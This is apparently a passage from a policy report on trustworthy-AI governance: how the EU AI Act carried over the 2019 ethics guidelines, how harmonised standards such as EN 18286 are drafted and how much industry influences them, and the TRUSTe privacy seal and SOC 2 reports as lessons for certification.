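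The guidelines came with a list of questions that organisations could use to assess themselves. Over 350 stakeholders tested the list in the second half of 2019, according to the European Commission's *Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI)*. The High-Level Expert Group on AI published a revised version in July 2020. *The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* explains that the group shortened the list, separated legal obligations from recommendations, and used fewer adjectives that are open to interpretation. Words such as "acceptable" and "appropriate" also make Microsoft's Standard hard for outsiders to test.

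An organisation using the better-worded list could pick the questions it considered relevant and add its own. Inside Privacy's *EU High-Level Working Group Publishes Self Assessment for Trustworthy AI* pointed out that the list was not mandatory and that companies had no certification scheme to show they had followed it.

### What the AI Act kept and dropped

*High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (Ferrario, 2026) treats the 2019 guidelines as the basis of the AI Act's idea of trustworthiness. The Act's preamble lists all of the guidelines' seven requirements, but as non-binding principles. The binding duties are in the articles. The law firm Osborne Clarke has marked up the articles with the latest changes in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

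| 2019 requirement | Main articles for high-risk systems | What the Act did with it |
|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | 14 | Kept oversight: a person must be able to override or stop the system. The aim of empowering users has no article of its own |
| Technical robustness and safety | 9, 15 | Kept, as a duty to manage risks and to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity |
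| Privacy and data governance | 10 | Kept rules on the quality of data. Privacy stays in data-protection law |
| Transparency | 12, 13 | Kept, as automatic logs and instructions for deployers. Dropped openness about business models |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | 10, 16 | Narrowed to looking for bias in data, correcting it, and making systems accessible to disabled people |
| Societal and environmental well-being | None | Left to voluntary codes of conduct |
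| Accountability | 17 | Kept, as a quality management system that sets out who is responsible for what. Redress is weaker than the guidelines wanted |

Some requirements became much firmer. For example, the guidelines suggested "traceability mechanisms", but Article 12 requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically over its lifetime. An inspector can check this regardless of their views on ethics.

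The Act keeps less of what the guidelines said about fairness. There, fairness included involving the people affected throughout a system's life. Under the Act, providers, the companies that develop a system or sell it under their own name, must examine their data for biases that could harm people or lead to unlawful discrimination, and take appropriate measures against them. The Act imposes no general duty to involve the people affected and sets no maximum difference between groups.

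Societal and environmental well-being is the only one of the guidelines' seven principles with no article among the Act's high-risk requirements. The preamble encourages companies to follow the rest of the guidelines voluntarily, and the Act calls for standards on reporting energy use. A provider can therefore meet its high-risk duties without considering the environment.

The Act gives national regulators power over companies, which the guidelines could not do. Regulators can demand documents, order a provider to withdraw a system, and fine it up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. In Bovens's sense, they are a forum that can impose consequences. The Act gives less power to the people affected by a system. They can complain to the regulator and, for some decisions, ask the deployer to explain what part the AI played, but the Act itself gives them no right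 to compensation.

Regulators mostly get involved after a system is on the market. The Act lists high-risk uses such as hiring, credit scoring and policing. For nearly all of them, the provider assesses its own system before selling it, signs a declaration and applies the CE marking also used on toys and electrical goods. Only biometric systems on that list, which identify or categorise people by features such as their faces, may need an outside certifier. For AI inside products such as medical devices, the need for one depends on the law for that product.

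### Trustworthiness as acceptable risk

In *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI act*, Johann Laux, Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt argue that the Act is wrong to treat an AI system as trustworthy if the law accepts its risks. They start from a 2020 policy paper in which the Commission blamed the slow uptake of AI on a lack of trust and promised an "ecosystem of trust". The Commission's 2021 proposal for the Act sorted systems by risk. It banned those with "unacceptable" risks and required high-risk systems to be assessed before sale to ensure "a high level of trustworthiness".

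Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt call this a simplistic view of trust, and they doubt that it will produce the public confidence the Commission wants. People's trust in a system may not match how trustworthy it is. Suppose a welfare office uses software to select claimants for fraud investigations, and experts consider the software's error rate acceptable. If the office never answers appeals, a claimant may still have good reason to distrust the arrangement, and a better error rate would not remove that reason.

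The final Act still depends on the word "acceptable". Article 9 requires providers to reduce risks as far as technically feasible, and the remaining risk must be "judged to be acceptable". The article does not specify who judges. In practice the provider judges first, and a regulator may disagree later.

*Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act* (2023) criticised an early draft on similar grounds. The Commission wanted providers to reduce risks as far as possible, which appeared to avoid political argument about how much risk a benefit can justify. The paper preferred the European Parliament's version because it was more open about weighing costs against benefits and about who was qualified to do so. The paper argued that such judgements will not make AI more trustworthy unless the people making them have some legitimacy.

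The obvious reply is that a law needs a test that someone can apply, such as whether a company kept logs, because a regulator can't fine a company for being unworthy of trust. *Legal Provocations for HCI* (2022) comes close to this reply when it observes that the Act defines trustworthiness in law, so it is no longer a matter of personal or professional opinion. *How the EU AI Act Seeks to Establish an Epistemic Environment* offers a more sympathetic reading of the Act than Laux and his colleagues do. Few people can inspect an AI system themselves, so the Act supplies proxies such as the CE marking, and regulators oversee how companies use them.

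This is a good defence of using risk as the legal test, but a weaker one of the word "trustworthy", which the EU did not need. A toaster with a CE marking can be sold legally without being called trustworthy. The reply also depends on the test being decidable, and much of it isn't yet. Accuracy must be "appropriate" and data "sufficiently representative", and the EU gave standards bodies the job of turning those words into procedures and numbers.

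### From a request to a presumption of conformity

Since 1985, EU product law has set the essential requirements and left the technical detail to European standards. In May 2023, before the AI Act existed, the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies that work together, to write standards for AI by April 2025, according to slides in a Council of the EU document. The bodies missed the deadline, and in 2025 the Commission replaced the request with one that matched the final Act. The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists ten areas for the standards to cover: risk management, data, logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management and conformity assessment.

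A joint committee called JTC 21 drafts the standards, and its experts join through their national standards bodies. The European Commission told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that seven Commission officials were registered with the committee as observers. They explained the law and commented on drafts but did not write them. The Commission also said that about a dozen officials reviewed every draft in February 2025 and found problems with the standards' level of technical detail, structure and scope, and with how they fitted together.

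A finished draft goes to a public enquiry, in which anyone can comment through the national bodies. If the result is positive, the members normally hold a formal vote on the final text. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) announced that, as an exceptional and temporary measure, AI standards could skip this vote after a positive enquiry. The committee would then deal with comments from the enquiry in the next version. This saves time, but companies may use a standard for a while before the committee fills gaps found during the enquiry.

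The Commission then assesses the standard against a checklist. The wording should leave no room for arbitrary choices, and the tests should be reproducible. If the Commission is satisfied, it cites the standard in the Official Journal, where the EU publishes its laws. Until then, following the standard has no special legal effect. If a standard is inadequate, the Commission can write its own "common specifications", although it told the Ombudsman that it had no plans to do so at that stage.

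Citation gives the standard its legal effect, the presumption of conformity. If a provider designs its logs according to a cited standard on logging, a regulator who finds the logs inadequate must prove that they break the law. The provider may use another method, but then it must show that the logs comply. For biometric systems, following cited standards can also let the provider assess itself where it would otherwise need an outside certifier.

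The presumption applies only to the legal requirements the standard covers, as the European Commission noted in its 2025 request, so meeting a standard on logging does not help a provider whose data are biased. Each cited standard will have an annex showing which of the Act's requirements its clauses cover. Regulators can also disprove conformity in a particular case. If the European Parliament or a member state believes the standard itself is inadequate, it can file a formal objection, and the Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the citation.

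### EN 18286, the first AI Act standard

EN 18286:2026, on quality management, was the first standard to complete this process. It apparently didn't use the shortcut, since its catalogue entry, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), gives 11 June 2026 as the end of the formal vote. CEN and CENELEC adopted the standard on 12 July. The Commission cited it on 14 October in Implementing Decision 2026/2274, according to the policy tracker Digital Policy Alert.

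The standard specifies how organisations in any industry that provide AI systems should set up, run and maintain a quality management system. It mainly supports Article 17 of the Act, which requires written policies and procedures for designing and testing systems, managing data and risks, reporting serious incidents, keeping records and dealing with regulators. The article also requires an accountability framework that sets out the responsibilities of managers and staff.

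EN 18286 addresses risk management, human oversight, data quality and cybersecurity as things that a company has to organise. The consumer organisation ANEC, which helped to write the standard, noted that it covers these topics when welcoming it in CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026). The detailed requirements for systems belong in other standards, so complying with EN 18286 does not show that a particular system meets Articles 9 to 15, which cover risk management, data, documentation, logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

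Under the Commission's checklist, requirements should also concern the product rather than the company's competence or resources. EN 18286 fits that rule awkwardly because Article 17 itself regulates how a company works.

CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* says "This standard changes everything". That is a strong claim for a document about one article, particularly when most of its companion standards are unfinished. The draft on risk management, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), only went to enquiry in May 2026. In July, the standards on logging (CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026)) and cybersecurity (CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282* (2026)) were also still drafts.

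Luxembourg's Portail Qualité gives a more encouraging count for JTC 21, with 18 documents published and 35 in development. But the 18 include a standard on the competence of professional AI ethicists and technical reports, such as one on environmentally sustainable AI. These may be useful, but they do not give a provider any presumption of conformity. Until the Commission cites standards for Articles 9 to 15, each provider must decide for itself what "appropriate" accuracy means and be ready to defend its answer.

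### Why ISO/IEC 42001 was not enough

The Commission prefers international standards where they fit the law, so it considered whether ISO/IEC 42001 could give a presumption of conformity with Article 17. It ruled the standard unsuitable, telling the Ombudsman that it had found "foundational differences" between the two texts in the meaning of risk and the purpose of the management system.

ISO's management standards define risk as the effect of uncertainty, usually on an organisation's own objectives, and that effect can be good or bad. The AI Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, and addresses harm to people's health, safety and fundamental rights. If a system wrongly stops the benefits of 200 people a year, the risk to the company that sells it might be a lost contract and bad publicity, and the company could insure itself against both. That insurance would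 not help the 200 people, whose losses are the risk the Act addresses.

The contrast is smaller in practice because an assessment under ISO/IEC 42001 also covers individuals and society, but there is no regulator to overrule the company's view of what is acceptable.

ISO/IEC 42001 helps an organisation to pursue its own AI policy and keep improving, with legal duties as one consideration. The quality management system required by Article 17 is meant to ensure that the provider complies with the Act. Article 17 applies to all of a provider's high-risk systems, whereas a company seeking an ISO certificate may leave an awkward product out of the certificate's scope.

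A certified company will probably be able to reuse many of its records, internal audits and job descriptions. But the certificate does not show a buyer that the seller complies with the Act. A drawback of the Commission's decision was that JTC 21 had to write a separate standard while the Act's deadlines were approaching.

### A law that waited for its standards

The rules for the listed high-risk uses were due to apply on 2 August 2026. Regulation 2026/1744, an amending law that came into force six days earlier, postponed them (Future of Life Institute, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

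| Type of high-risk system | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The European Union gave its reasons in the preamble. Standards, common specifications and other guidance were late, and the national authorities that would enforce the rules had not been set up on time. Keeping the original date risked significantly increasing companies' costs.

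The case for delay has some merit. Without standards, providers would have had to guess at the meaning of the Act, and regulators in different countries might have given them different answers. But slow work in a private committee also helped postpone a public law, which benefits companies whose experts may sit on that committee. That is a bad incentive even if nobody stalled on purpose. Governments share the blame with the standards bodies, because they were responsible for setting up the national authorities.

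The change was at least more accountable than Google's change to its principles. The European Parliament adopted its position on 16 June and the Council, which represents national governments, took its decision on 29 June, and their reasons are public. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) states that the change is meant to ease compliance without reducing the level of protection. During the delay, though, people affected by high-risk systems lack the protection of these rules and have to rely on older laws, such as those on data protection and discrimination.

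For systems already on sale, the delay can last much longer. If a provider has lawfully put one unit of a type and model on the market before the deadline, it may keep selling identical units without meeting the new requirements, as long as it does not significantly change the design. This spares companies from rebuilding old products, but it also gives a company with a doubtful product a reason to launch it by November 2027.

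It may be hard to tell when an AI system has changed enough to lose this exemption. Ferrario discusses a related problem with the Act's requirement for a new assessment after a "substantial modification". In his example, a hospital uses AI to sort emergency patients into high and low priority. During an outbreak of a respiratory disease, the provider retrains the model in overnight updates, adds fairness constraints for older patients, and introduces a new kind of explanation. The hospital's own engineers make further changes. The provider insists it is the same system, while many of the clinicians consider it a different one that needs a full assessment.

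Ferrario proposes that a system remains the same only if it keeps its function, its requirements, and the degree to which it meets them. By this test, the triage system has probably become a new one, unless its documentation provided for the changes in advance. The proposal is philosophical and he has not tried it on real assessments, but he sensibly advises providers to describe a system's intended purpose precisely enough for someone to test.

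The amending law also relaxed some rules and tightened others. Companies no longer have to ensure that their staff understand AI to a sufficient level, only to take measures that support such understanding. Registration became simpler for some systems that are exempted from the high-risk category, and more organisations may now process sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, where this is strictly necessary for detecting bias. The law also banned AI systems intended to create sexual images of identifiable people without their consent.

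The Commission must now make sure standards or other guidance are ready in time. The new dates are fixed, so if the standards are late again, the high-risk rules will apply without them unless the EU amends the Act a second time.

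## Who writes the European definitions

Many of the people who write AI standards at CEN and CENELEC work for companies that sell AI. The same was true of the expert group that wrote the EU's 2019 ethics guidelines. An official body's definition can therefore reflect vendors' preferences, depending on who took part and who had the final say.

### The expert group and its red lines

The Commission set up its expert group in 2018. EUobserver's *How Big Tech dominates EU's AI ethics group* (2022) counted 56 members: 26 from business, 21 academics, six from civil society organisations and three from public agencies. Metzinger gives the membership as 52, so EUobserver's total may include replacements. Google, IBM, Airbus, BMW and the online fashion retailer Zalando had seats. According to internal documents, the original plan had fewer corporate representatives and more from civil society.

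Business representatives held just under half the seats, and at least nine of the academics and civil society representatives belonged to institutions with funding links to large technology companies. For example, Google and Microsoft funded Luciano Floridi's laboratory at Oxford, and Andrea Renda held a Google-funded chair at the College of Europe. Both told EUobserver that the money had not affected their advice. Outsiders can't check how the Commission dealt with such ties, because it refused to release the members' declarations of independence, citing personal data.

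According to AlgorithmWatch's *No red lines*, Metzinger and Urs Bergmann of Zalando had the job of defining "red lines", or uses of AI that Europe should rule out. Their list included autonomous weapons and social scoring by governments, according to an article reposted by the Michael Dukakis Institute. Metzinger says the group's chair, the former Nokia executive Pekka Ala-Pietilä, later told him to remove every reference to "non-negotiable" uses. By his account, industry representatives had threatened to leave if the word stayed. The draft of December 2018 presented the proposed red lines as "critical concerns". In March 2019, Metzinger called the guidelines "strongly industry-dominated" in *AI at the service of society*, his slides for the European Parliament.

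The change of wording is on record, but the evidence for the ultimatum is Metzinger's own account. Haggstrom (2019), in *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, shares Metzinger's disappointment, but he had helped Metzinger draft text that the group didn't use, so he is hardly a neutral witness.

Other members disagreed about the group as a whole. Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, who ran the trade association DigitalEurope, called it "very diverse". Thiébault Weber of the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) said the process was "not a democratic process at all", and that his organisation got in only when one of its member unions gave up a seat. Ursula Pachl of the consumer organisation BEUC thought the recommendations on regulation ended up "rather watered-down". But industry didn't win every argument, and other members refused when Google's representative proposed pasting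 part of Google's own ethics guidelines into the text.

The group could only advise. In 2020, two of its ethicists complained in *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics* (*Tagesspiegel Background*) that the Commission had not listened to its own experts. The AI Act later banned social scoring, so even if industry did force the red lines out of the guidelines, it did not keep all of them out of the law. The Act doesn't cover military AI.

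### Two counts of the same committee

JTC 21, the committee that drafts the AI Act standards, has more direct influence, because companies that follow its standards can gain a presumption of conformity. The committee publishes no list of members, but *Bias baked in*, by the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory, identified 143 people. The group searched LinkedIn for people who mentioned the committee, then added others whom colleagues' posts described as members and a few from conference profiles and similar pages.

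| Background | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Corporations | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Academia and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Others | 29 | 20% |

Companies and consultancies make up 55% of Corporate Europe Observatory's list of JTC 21 members. The organisation acknowledges that the list is incomplete and that it could not confirm everyone's membership. It sees no reason to expect a bias in who mentions the committee online, but this is doubtful because consultants can win clients by advertising a seat, while civil servants gain little from it.

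The European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) acknowledged that industry "still represents the majority of participants", and put the number of registered experts at more than 200. A year later, the Commission told the Ombudsman that civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half. It took this figure from a questionnaire that the committee's own task group on inclusiveness had launched in March 2025. The results are on a CEN-CENELEC platform that the public can't access, and the Commission gave no response rate.

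Both counts could be accurate. If all 24 consultants in Corporate Europe Observatory's sample had called themselves "independents", only the 54 corporate employees, or 38% of the sample, would have counted as industry. The samples also differ. If the committee had exactly 200 experts, and none of the 57 missing from the LinkedIn list worked for a company or consultancy, the 78 on the list who did would be 39% of the committee. The questionnaire could also be skewed if people who care about diversity were more likely to answer it.

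The membership of national committees is better evidence, because some countries publish it and national delegations cast the votes on drafts. Corporate Europe Observatory found that industry made up more than half of the French, British and Dutch AI committees. Civil society had 4% of the places in France and two of the 89 in Britain. These figures don't depend on who uses LinkedIn, but three countries can't represent all of Europe.

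### From numbers to influence

A headcount includes many people who do little. An officer on one national committee said about 20 people followed the work and at most five wrote the standards. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Setting the rules of their own game* (2025) reports that Microsoft representatives regularly head the German, British and Irish delegations to JTC 21. They must present the position their national committee has agreed on, but they can help shape it beforehand.

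Companies with offices in several countries can also join several national committees, as interviewees told the Oxford researchers about ISO and IEC. An anonymous expert told Corporate Europe Observatory that people from seven countries had voiced very similar opinions and turned out to have the same line manager. Camille Dornier, who followed the committee for BEUC, described a milder case on the record, in which an expert representing one country defended a comment by a colleague from the same company who represented another country.

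Existing company rules can influence a standard before anyone votes. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, who took part in standard-setting for years, said drafting often starts with an empty page and a call for contributions. A company with an internal policy can submit it, and the closer the standard stays to that policy, the less the company has to change. Microsoft, with its Responsible AI Standard, is well placed to do this. One of its employees edited ISO/IEC 42001 and then became editor of the corresponding project in JTC 21.

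Vendors' influence on that project also had limits. According to an expert who sat on both committees, large US technology companies pushed hard for Europe to use ISO/IEC 42001 as its quality management standard. The argument delayed the work by more than a year, but the companies lost. JTC 21 went through the text line by line and departed from it where European law required.

### Why employers' names are not public

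Even on the committee's internal platform, the list of members shows only the national standards body that appointed each expert, not the expert's employer. Consultants don't have to declare their clients publicly. Under CEN-CENELEC's code of conduct, participants who use information from meetings that is not in the official minutes may not reveal other participants' identity or affiliation without consent. Corporate Europe Observatory quotes the rule without this condition, which makes it sound like a complete ban. Still, one participant from a non-profit thought the confidentiality rules were so broad that they prevented even discussing who was on the committee.

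The European Commission defended keeping lists and minutes closed, citing data protection and copyright, and pointed out that anyone could ask to join through a national body. It later added that releasing preparatory documents would harm CEN and CENELEC's commercial interests. Data protection is a fair reason for caution about individuals, but it doesn't explain why the public can't see a table, without names, of how many experts each company employs.

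Joining is also expensive. Members pay fees to their national body, and experts typically cover their own travel and hotels. One non-profit waited nine months just for access to documents. EU law recognises four organisations that represent interests with less money, and the EU helps to fund them. The European Commission gave these average yearly grants, which cover their work on standards of every kind:

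| Organisation | Represents | EU grants | Role in JTC 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SBS | Small firms | €1.65 million | Leads the working group on risk and quality management |
| ANEC | Consumers | €1.37 million | Has experts in every working group |
| ECOS | Environmental groups | €833,000 | Mainly monitors |
| ETUC | Workers | €366,000 | Leads the inclusiveness task group |

These organisations can propose wording, argue against a draft and lead a group, but they can't vote on the result. Their influence is greatest in the working groups, which seek consensus. EN 18286, for example, came from the group that SBS leads. The organisations also have no automatic right to join the ISO and IEC committees, where many of the texts begin. In late 2024, more than a third of the standards under development in JTC 21 closely resembled international ones.

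ETUC tries to make the committee's work easier to follow. Its *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), for instance, reported two decisions by CEN and CENELEC's technical board to support that work. The newsletter had about 500 subscribers when the Commission replied to the Ombudsman, and anyone can read it online. It helps readers follow what the committee is doing, but it can't replace a record of who argued for what.

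### The case for industry expertise

The European Commission argues that industry has to play a central role because turning a law into technical specifications takes people who know how the systems work, and because companies are the main users of the standards. Corporate Europe Observatory wanted rules like those for the Commission's own expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. The Commission replied that such a rule would exclude anyone who provides AI systems.

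That is a strong argument against excluding companies, because a logging standard written without engineers might require records that no system can produce. But it does not justify secrecy, since the committee could keep every company's experts and still publish where they work.

Technical expertise also has limits. An engineer can explain how to measure the gap between men's and women's selection rates, but has no special authority to decide how large a gap is acceptable. The draft European standard on bias, prEN 18283, opened for public comment in October 2026. In *Under the EU AI Act, AI Companies Still Decide What “Fair” Means*, Napolitano (2026) expects the standard to help determine what counts as fair under Article 10 of the Act.

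The Commission responds that it asked CEN and CENELEC to gather expertise in fundamental rights, and that more specialists in these rights take part than in other product-safety work. Participants include 5Rights, a children's rights group, and Equinet, a network of equality bodies. Even so, a standard may specify only a procedure, as ISO/IEC 42001 does. JTC 21's chair, Sebastian Hallensleben, told Corporate Europe Observatory that standards bodies tend to focus on processes and that this makes outcomes harder to enforce.

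### Two judgments and an inquiry

Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman on 16 July 2025. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, make consultants disclose their clients, make minutes and working documents public, and improve the balance of interests. The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry on 26 September. In her letter, she noted that CEN and CENELEC would have to make technical choices and also "broader discretionary choices" about safety and fundamental rights.

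The complaint relied on two judgments of the EU's Court of Justice. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), the court treated harmonised standards as part of EU law and stressed the European Commission's duty to monitor the standards bodies' work in detail. In January 2025, the Commission had told Corporate Europe Observatory, referring to the standards bodies, that it was "not responsible for the content they produce". Anjinho asked how that statement fitted with the judgment. The Commission replied that the quotation was incomplete, because it had also mentioned its power to refuse a standard. It accepted that it had a central role before, during and after drafting, but maintained that the technical content was up to the standards bodies.

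In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), the court found an overriding public interest in disclosing harmonised standards that form part of EU law. Corporate Europe Observatory wanted the drafting process to be equally open. The Commission answered that the judgment doesn't apply to drafts, minutes or contributions from experts, because a standard has no legal effect until it is cited in the Official Journal. In a letter of 30 April, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026), European Ombudsman Anjinho instead wrote that the court had taken no position on agendas, minutes or lists of participants. She asked for a meeting about the Commission's legal powers to require more transparency.

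Now that the Official Journal has cited EN 18286, even the Commission's narrow reading supports public access to its text. A rejected job applicant could therefore ask to see the standard, but she would have no clear right to learn who drafted it or who employed them.

Anjinho closed the case on 25 November 2026 and found no maladministration, according to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026). In her view, the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, reviewed the substance of standards before approving them, and was working to involve civil society more. But she encouraged it to use the means it has to get the bodies to make their procedures more transparent, and suggested ways to do so. Two days later, the European Ombudsman published a notice titled *Commission asked to enhance transparency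 around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

The finding clears the Commission of maladministration but doesn't establish that JTC 21 is balanced or independent of vendors. Anjinho's suggestions are not binding, so her influence, like that of the ombudsman in Bovens's example, depends on whether the Commission would be embarrassed to ignore her.

The European Parliament and national governments could go further by using a new law on European standards to require experts to disclose their employers and clients. The Commission proposed the law in October 2026 to replace the current regulation (Adach, 2026, *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*). *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reported that the proposal aims to cut the average time for a standard from six years to four and to widen participation by smaller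 firms. Without a disclosure rule, a faster process might increase the advantage of companies that can pay people to work on standards full-time.

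## Trust seals and audit reports in software: TRUSTe and Delve

Most frameworks for trustworthy AI are less than ten years old, so they show little about what happens to a trust label after thousands of companies have used it. Some software labels have longer records. TRUSTe, a US company, sold websites a privacy seal under rules it wrote itself, and websites that mistreated their visitors were more likely than others to have one. SOC 2 reports, which cover how well a company protects its customers' data, follow standards set by a professional body of accountants. In March 2026 an anonymous critic alleged that Delve, a start-up that helped companies obtain these reports, had been writing the auditors' conclusions itself, which Delve denies.

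### A privacy seal with few conditions

Edelman (2009) explains in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* that reputable companies founded TRUSTe because they preferred private certification to privacy rules from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. In 1999 the FTC endorsed such schemes as an alternative to comprehensive regulation. Wagner later accused the AI industry of similarly using ethics to avoid regulation.

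Websites paid TRUSTe up to $7,999 a year to display its seal, as eBay did on its registration page. A site had to publish a privacy policy, certify its own practices and accept complaints through TRUSTe. Some other rules repeated existing duties, such as the unsubscribe option that federal law required for marketing emails.

Since the rules mostly concerned disclosure, a site could treat its visitors badly and still qualify. Maxmoolah.com, for example, had the seal. It offered "free" gifts to people who completed a series of partner offers, and its privacy policy allowed it to share email addresses with other companies. In a test, giving the site one address led to 485 emails a week.

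TRUSTe rarely punished the companies it certified. It revoked two certifications in its first ten years. It received 3,416 complaints after the start of January 2003 and decided that none required a member to change anything. In 2004 it investigated a company called Gratis Internet and found no problem. The New York Attorney General later found that Gratis had sold the personal details of 7.2 million users, contrary to its privacy policy.

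### Edelman's half a million websites

Edelman wanted to know whether the seal helped visitors pick out safe sites. He looked up which of about half a million of the most visited websites TRUSTe had certified, and compared the results with safety ratings from the company SiteAdvisor. SiteAdvisor's software entered a different email address into each web form it found and counted the messages that followed. It also took the programs that sites offered, installed them on isolated virtual computers and scanned for spyware. Other tests looked for scams, excessive pop-ups and links to dangerous sites. Edelman counted a site as untrustworthy if it failed these tests.

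| | Trustworthy | Untrustworthy | Share untrustworthy |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRUSTe seal | 874 | 50 | 5.4% |
| No TRUSTe seal | 515,309 | 13,148 | 2.5% |

Sites with the seal were thus more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy, although the great majority were fine.

Edelman uses Bayes' rule to show that seeing a seal should raise a visitor's confidence only if trustworthy sites are more likely to have one than untrustworthy sites are. In the table, about 17 in every 10,000 trustworthy sites had the seal, compared with 38 in every 10,000 untrustworthy ones, so a visitor who knew nothing else about a site should have become more suspicious on seeing the seal.

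The gap could have other explanations. Certified sites tended to be complex, and a site with forms and downloads can fail SiteAdvisor's tests in more ways than a plain page. Edelman therefore repeated the analysis using only sites with forms or downloads. The link between the seal and untrustworthiness weakened but remained statistically significant. It also held when he controlled for a site's popularity and for whether its address ended in .com or .org.

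Edelman's choice of SiteAdvisor as the measure is more debatable. SiteAdvisor tested for spam and spyware, which TRUSTe's privacy seal didn't claim to exclude, and Edelman sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board. He argues that visitors took the seal as a general sign of good conduct, and so cared about the behaviour SiteAdvisor measured. That seems right, since the seal had "trust" in its name.

TRUSTe (2006) rejected an early version of the study, replying that 12% of applicants failed to earn certification and that every successful applicant had to change its policies, practices or website first. Both claims could be true without contradicting Edelman. If the applicants started out worse than average, removing 12% of them and editing the privacy policies of the rest might still leave a worse-than-average group.

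### Why doubtful sites wanted the seal

Economists call this problem adverse selection, in which an offer open to everyone attracts too many of the people or companies it suits least. In Spence's model, a signal separates good applicants from bad ones when the good ones can get it with less money or effort. TRUSTe's fee and paperwork were about as much of a burden for an honest site as for a dishonest one, and the dishonest site may have had more to gain.

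Suppose a seal costs $5,000 a year and brings in 1,000 extra registrations. An honest shop that makes $3 from each registration would lose $2,000 by buying it. A site that makes $10 from each by selling registrants' addresses would gain $5,000. A famous honest site might benefit even less than the shop, because visitors already trust it. Unless the certifier rejects sites that sell addresses, the seal will attract them instead of honest sites.

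TRUSTe had little financial reason to be strict with the sites it certified. Edelman's *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness* points out that a certifier that charges for each certificate earns nothing when it rejects an applicant. Stricter rules would also have discouraged renewals.

Visitors should eventually have learned to ignore the seal, and websites would then have stopped paying for it. Edelman suggests that visitors learned slowly. The first members were reputable, and later ones could profit from that reputation. His historical data fit this account. None of the 28 sites with the seal in January 1998 was untrustworthy, but 3.4% of the 1,554 sites with it in January 2006 were. (This is lower than the 5.4% above, probably because it includes certified sites outside the sample of popular ones.) However, he had no ratings from the 1990s, so he applied each site's current rating to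 its whole history.

A stricter rival seal, BBBOnLine Privacy, did better. Applicants had to belong to a local Better Business Bureau, have a satisfactory record of handling complaints, and meet about three dozen privacy rules. Three of its 287 sites in the sample, or 1%, were untrustworthy. With so few sites, the difference from uncertified sites was not statistically significant, and it disappeared among sites with forms or downloads. BBBOnLine had issued 631 certificates and had a backlog of applicants. It then closed the programme to new applicants, apparently because too few sites had chosen to join.

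### The FTC settlement

The FTC acted against TRUSTe in November 2014, eight years after TRUSTe dismissed Edelman's findings. TRUSTe had promised to recertify every member annually, but the FTC alleged that it had failed to do so more than 1,000 times between 2006 and January 2013. The FTC also accused TRUSTe of misrepresenting itself as a non-profit.

TRUSTe settled for $200,000 without admitting wrongdoing. In a statement quoted in PNRC's *FTC Penalizes TRUSTe* (2014), it said the companies it had failed to review were on multi-year contracts and accounted for less than 10% of the reviews due. Its chief executive added that 90% of the multi-year clients had two-year contracts and were reviewed every other year. This makes the lapse look more like a convenient shortcut than a sham, but visitors could not tell which seals were overdue for review.

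Consumer groups called the payment "far too low to deter future violations", according to MediaPost's *TRUSTe Finalizes Settlement With FTC*. The payment came to less than $200 for each missed review. The FTC replied that the sum reflected a significant portion of what clients had paid for those reviews.

In March 2015, the FTC (2015) approved the final order, which prohibits TRUSTe from misrepresenting its certification process, its corporate status or who takes part in its programmes. TRUSTe also had to keep records on its children's privacy programme for ten years and give the agency more detail about it. Inside Privacy noted that the order did not mention any consequences for the companies that held the seals.

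TRUSTe could therefore keep selling its seal under the same criteria, as long as it described the checks accurately. The FTC had a case because TRUSTe had promised "annual" reviews, which anyone could check against a list of dates. If it had promised only "regular" reviews, deception would have been much harder to prove. The settlement did not address Edelman's complaint that sites like Maxmoolah could meet the criteria.

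### What a SOC 2 report covers

The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) writes the standards for SOC 2 (System and Organization Controls 2) reports, in which an accounting firm gives its opinion on how a service company, such as a cloud provider, protects the data it handles. Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility* lists the subjects a report can address: security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. The list does not include fairness. An employer could use a report on the vendor of a tool that ranks job applicants to check whether the applicants' CVs are protected from theft, but not whether the tool treats women fairly.

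Only certified public accountants (CPAs) can issue the opinion, and state regulators license them. The Texas State Board of Public Accountancy, for instance, allows this kind of work only through a firm it has licensed.

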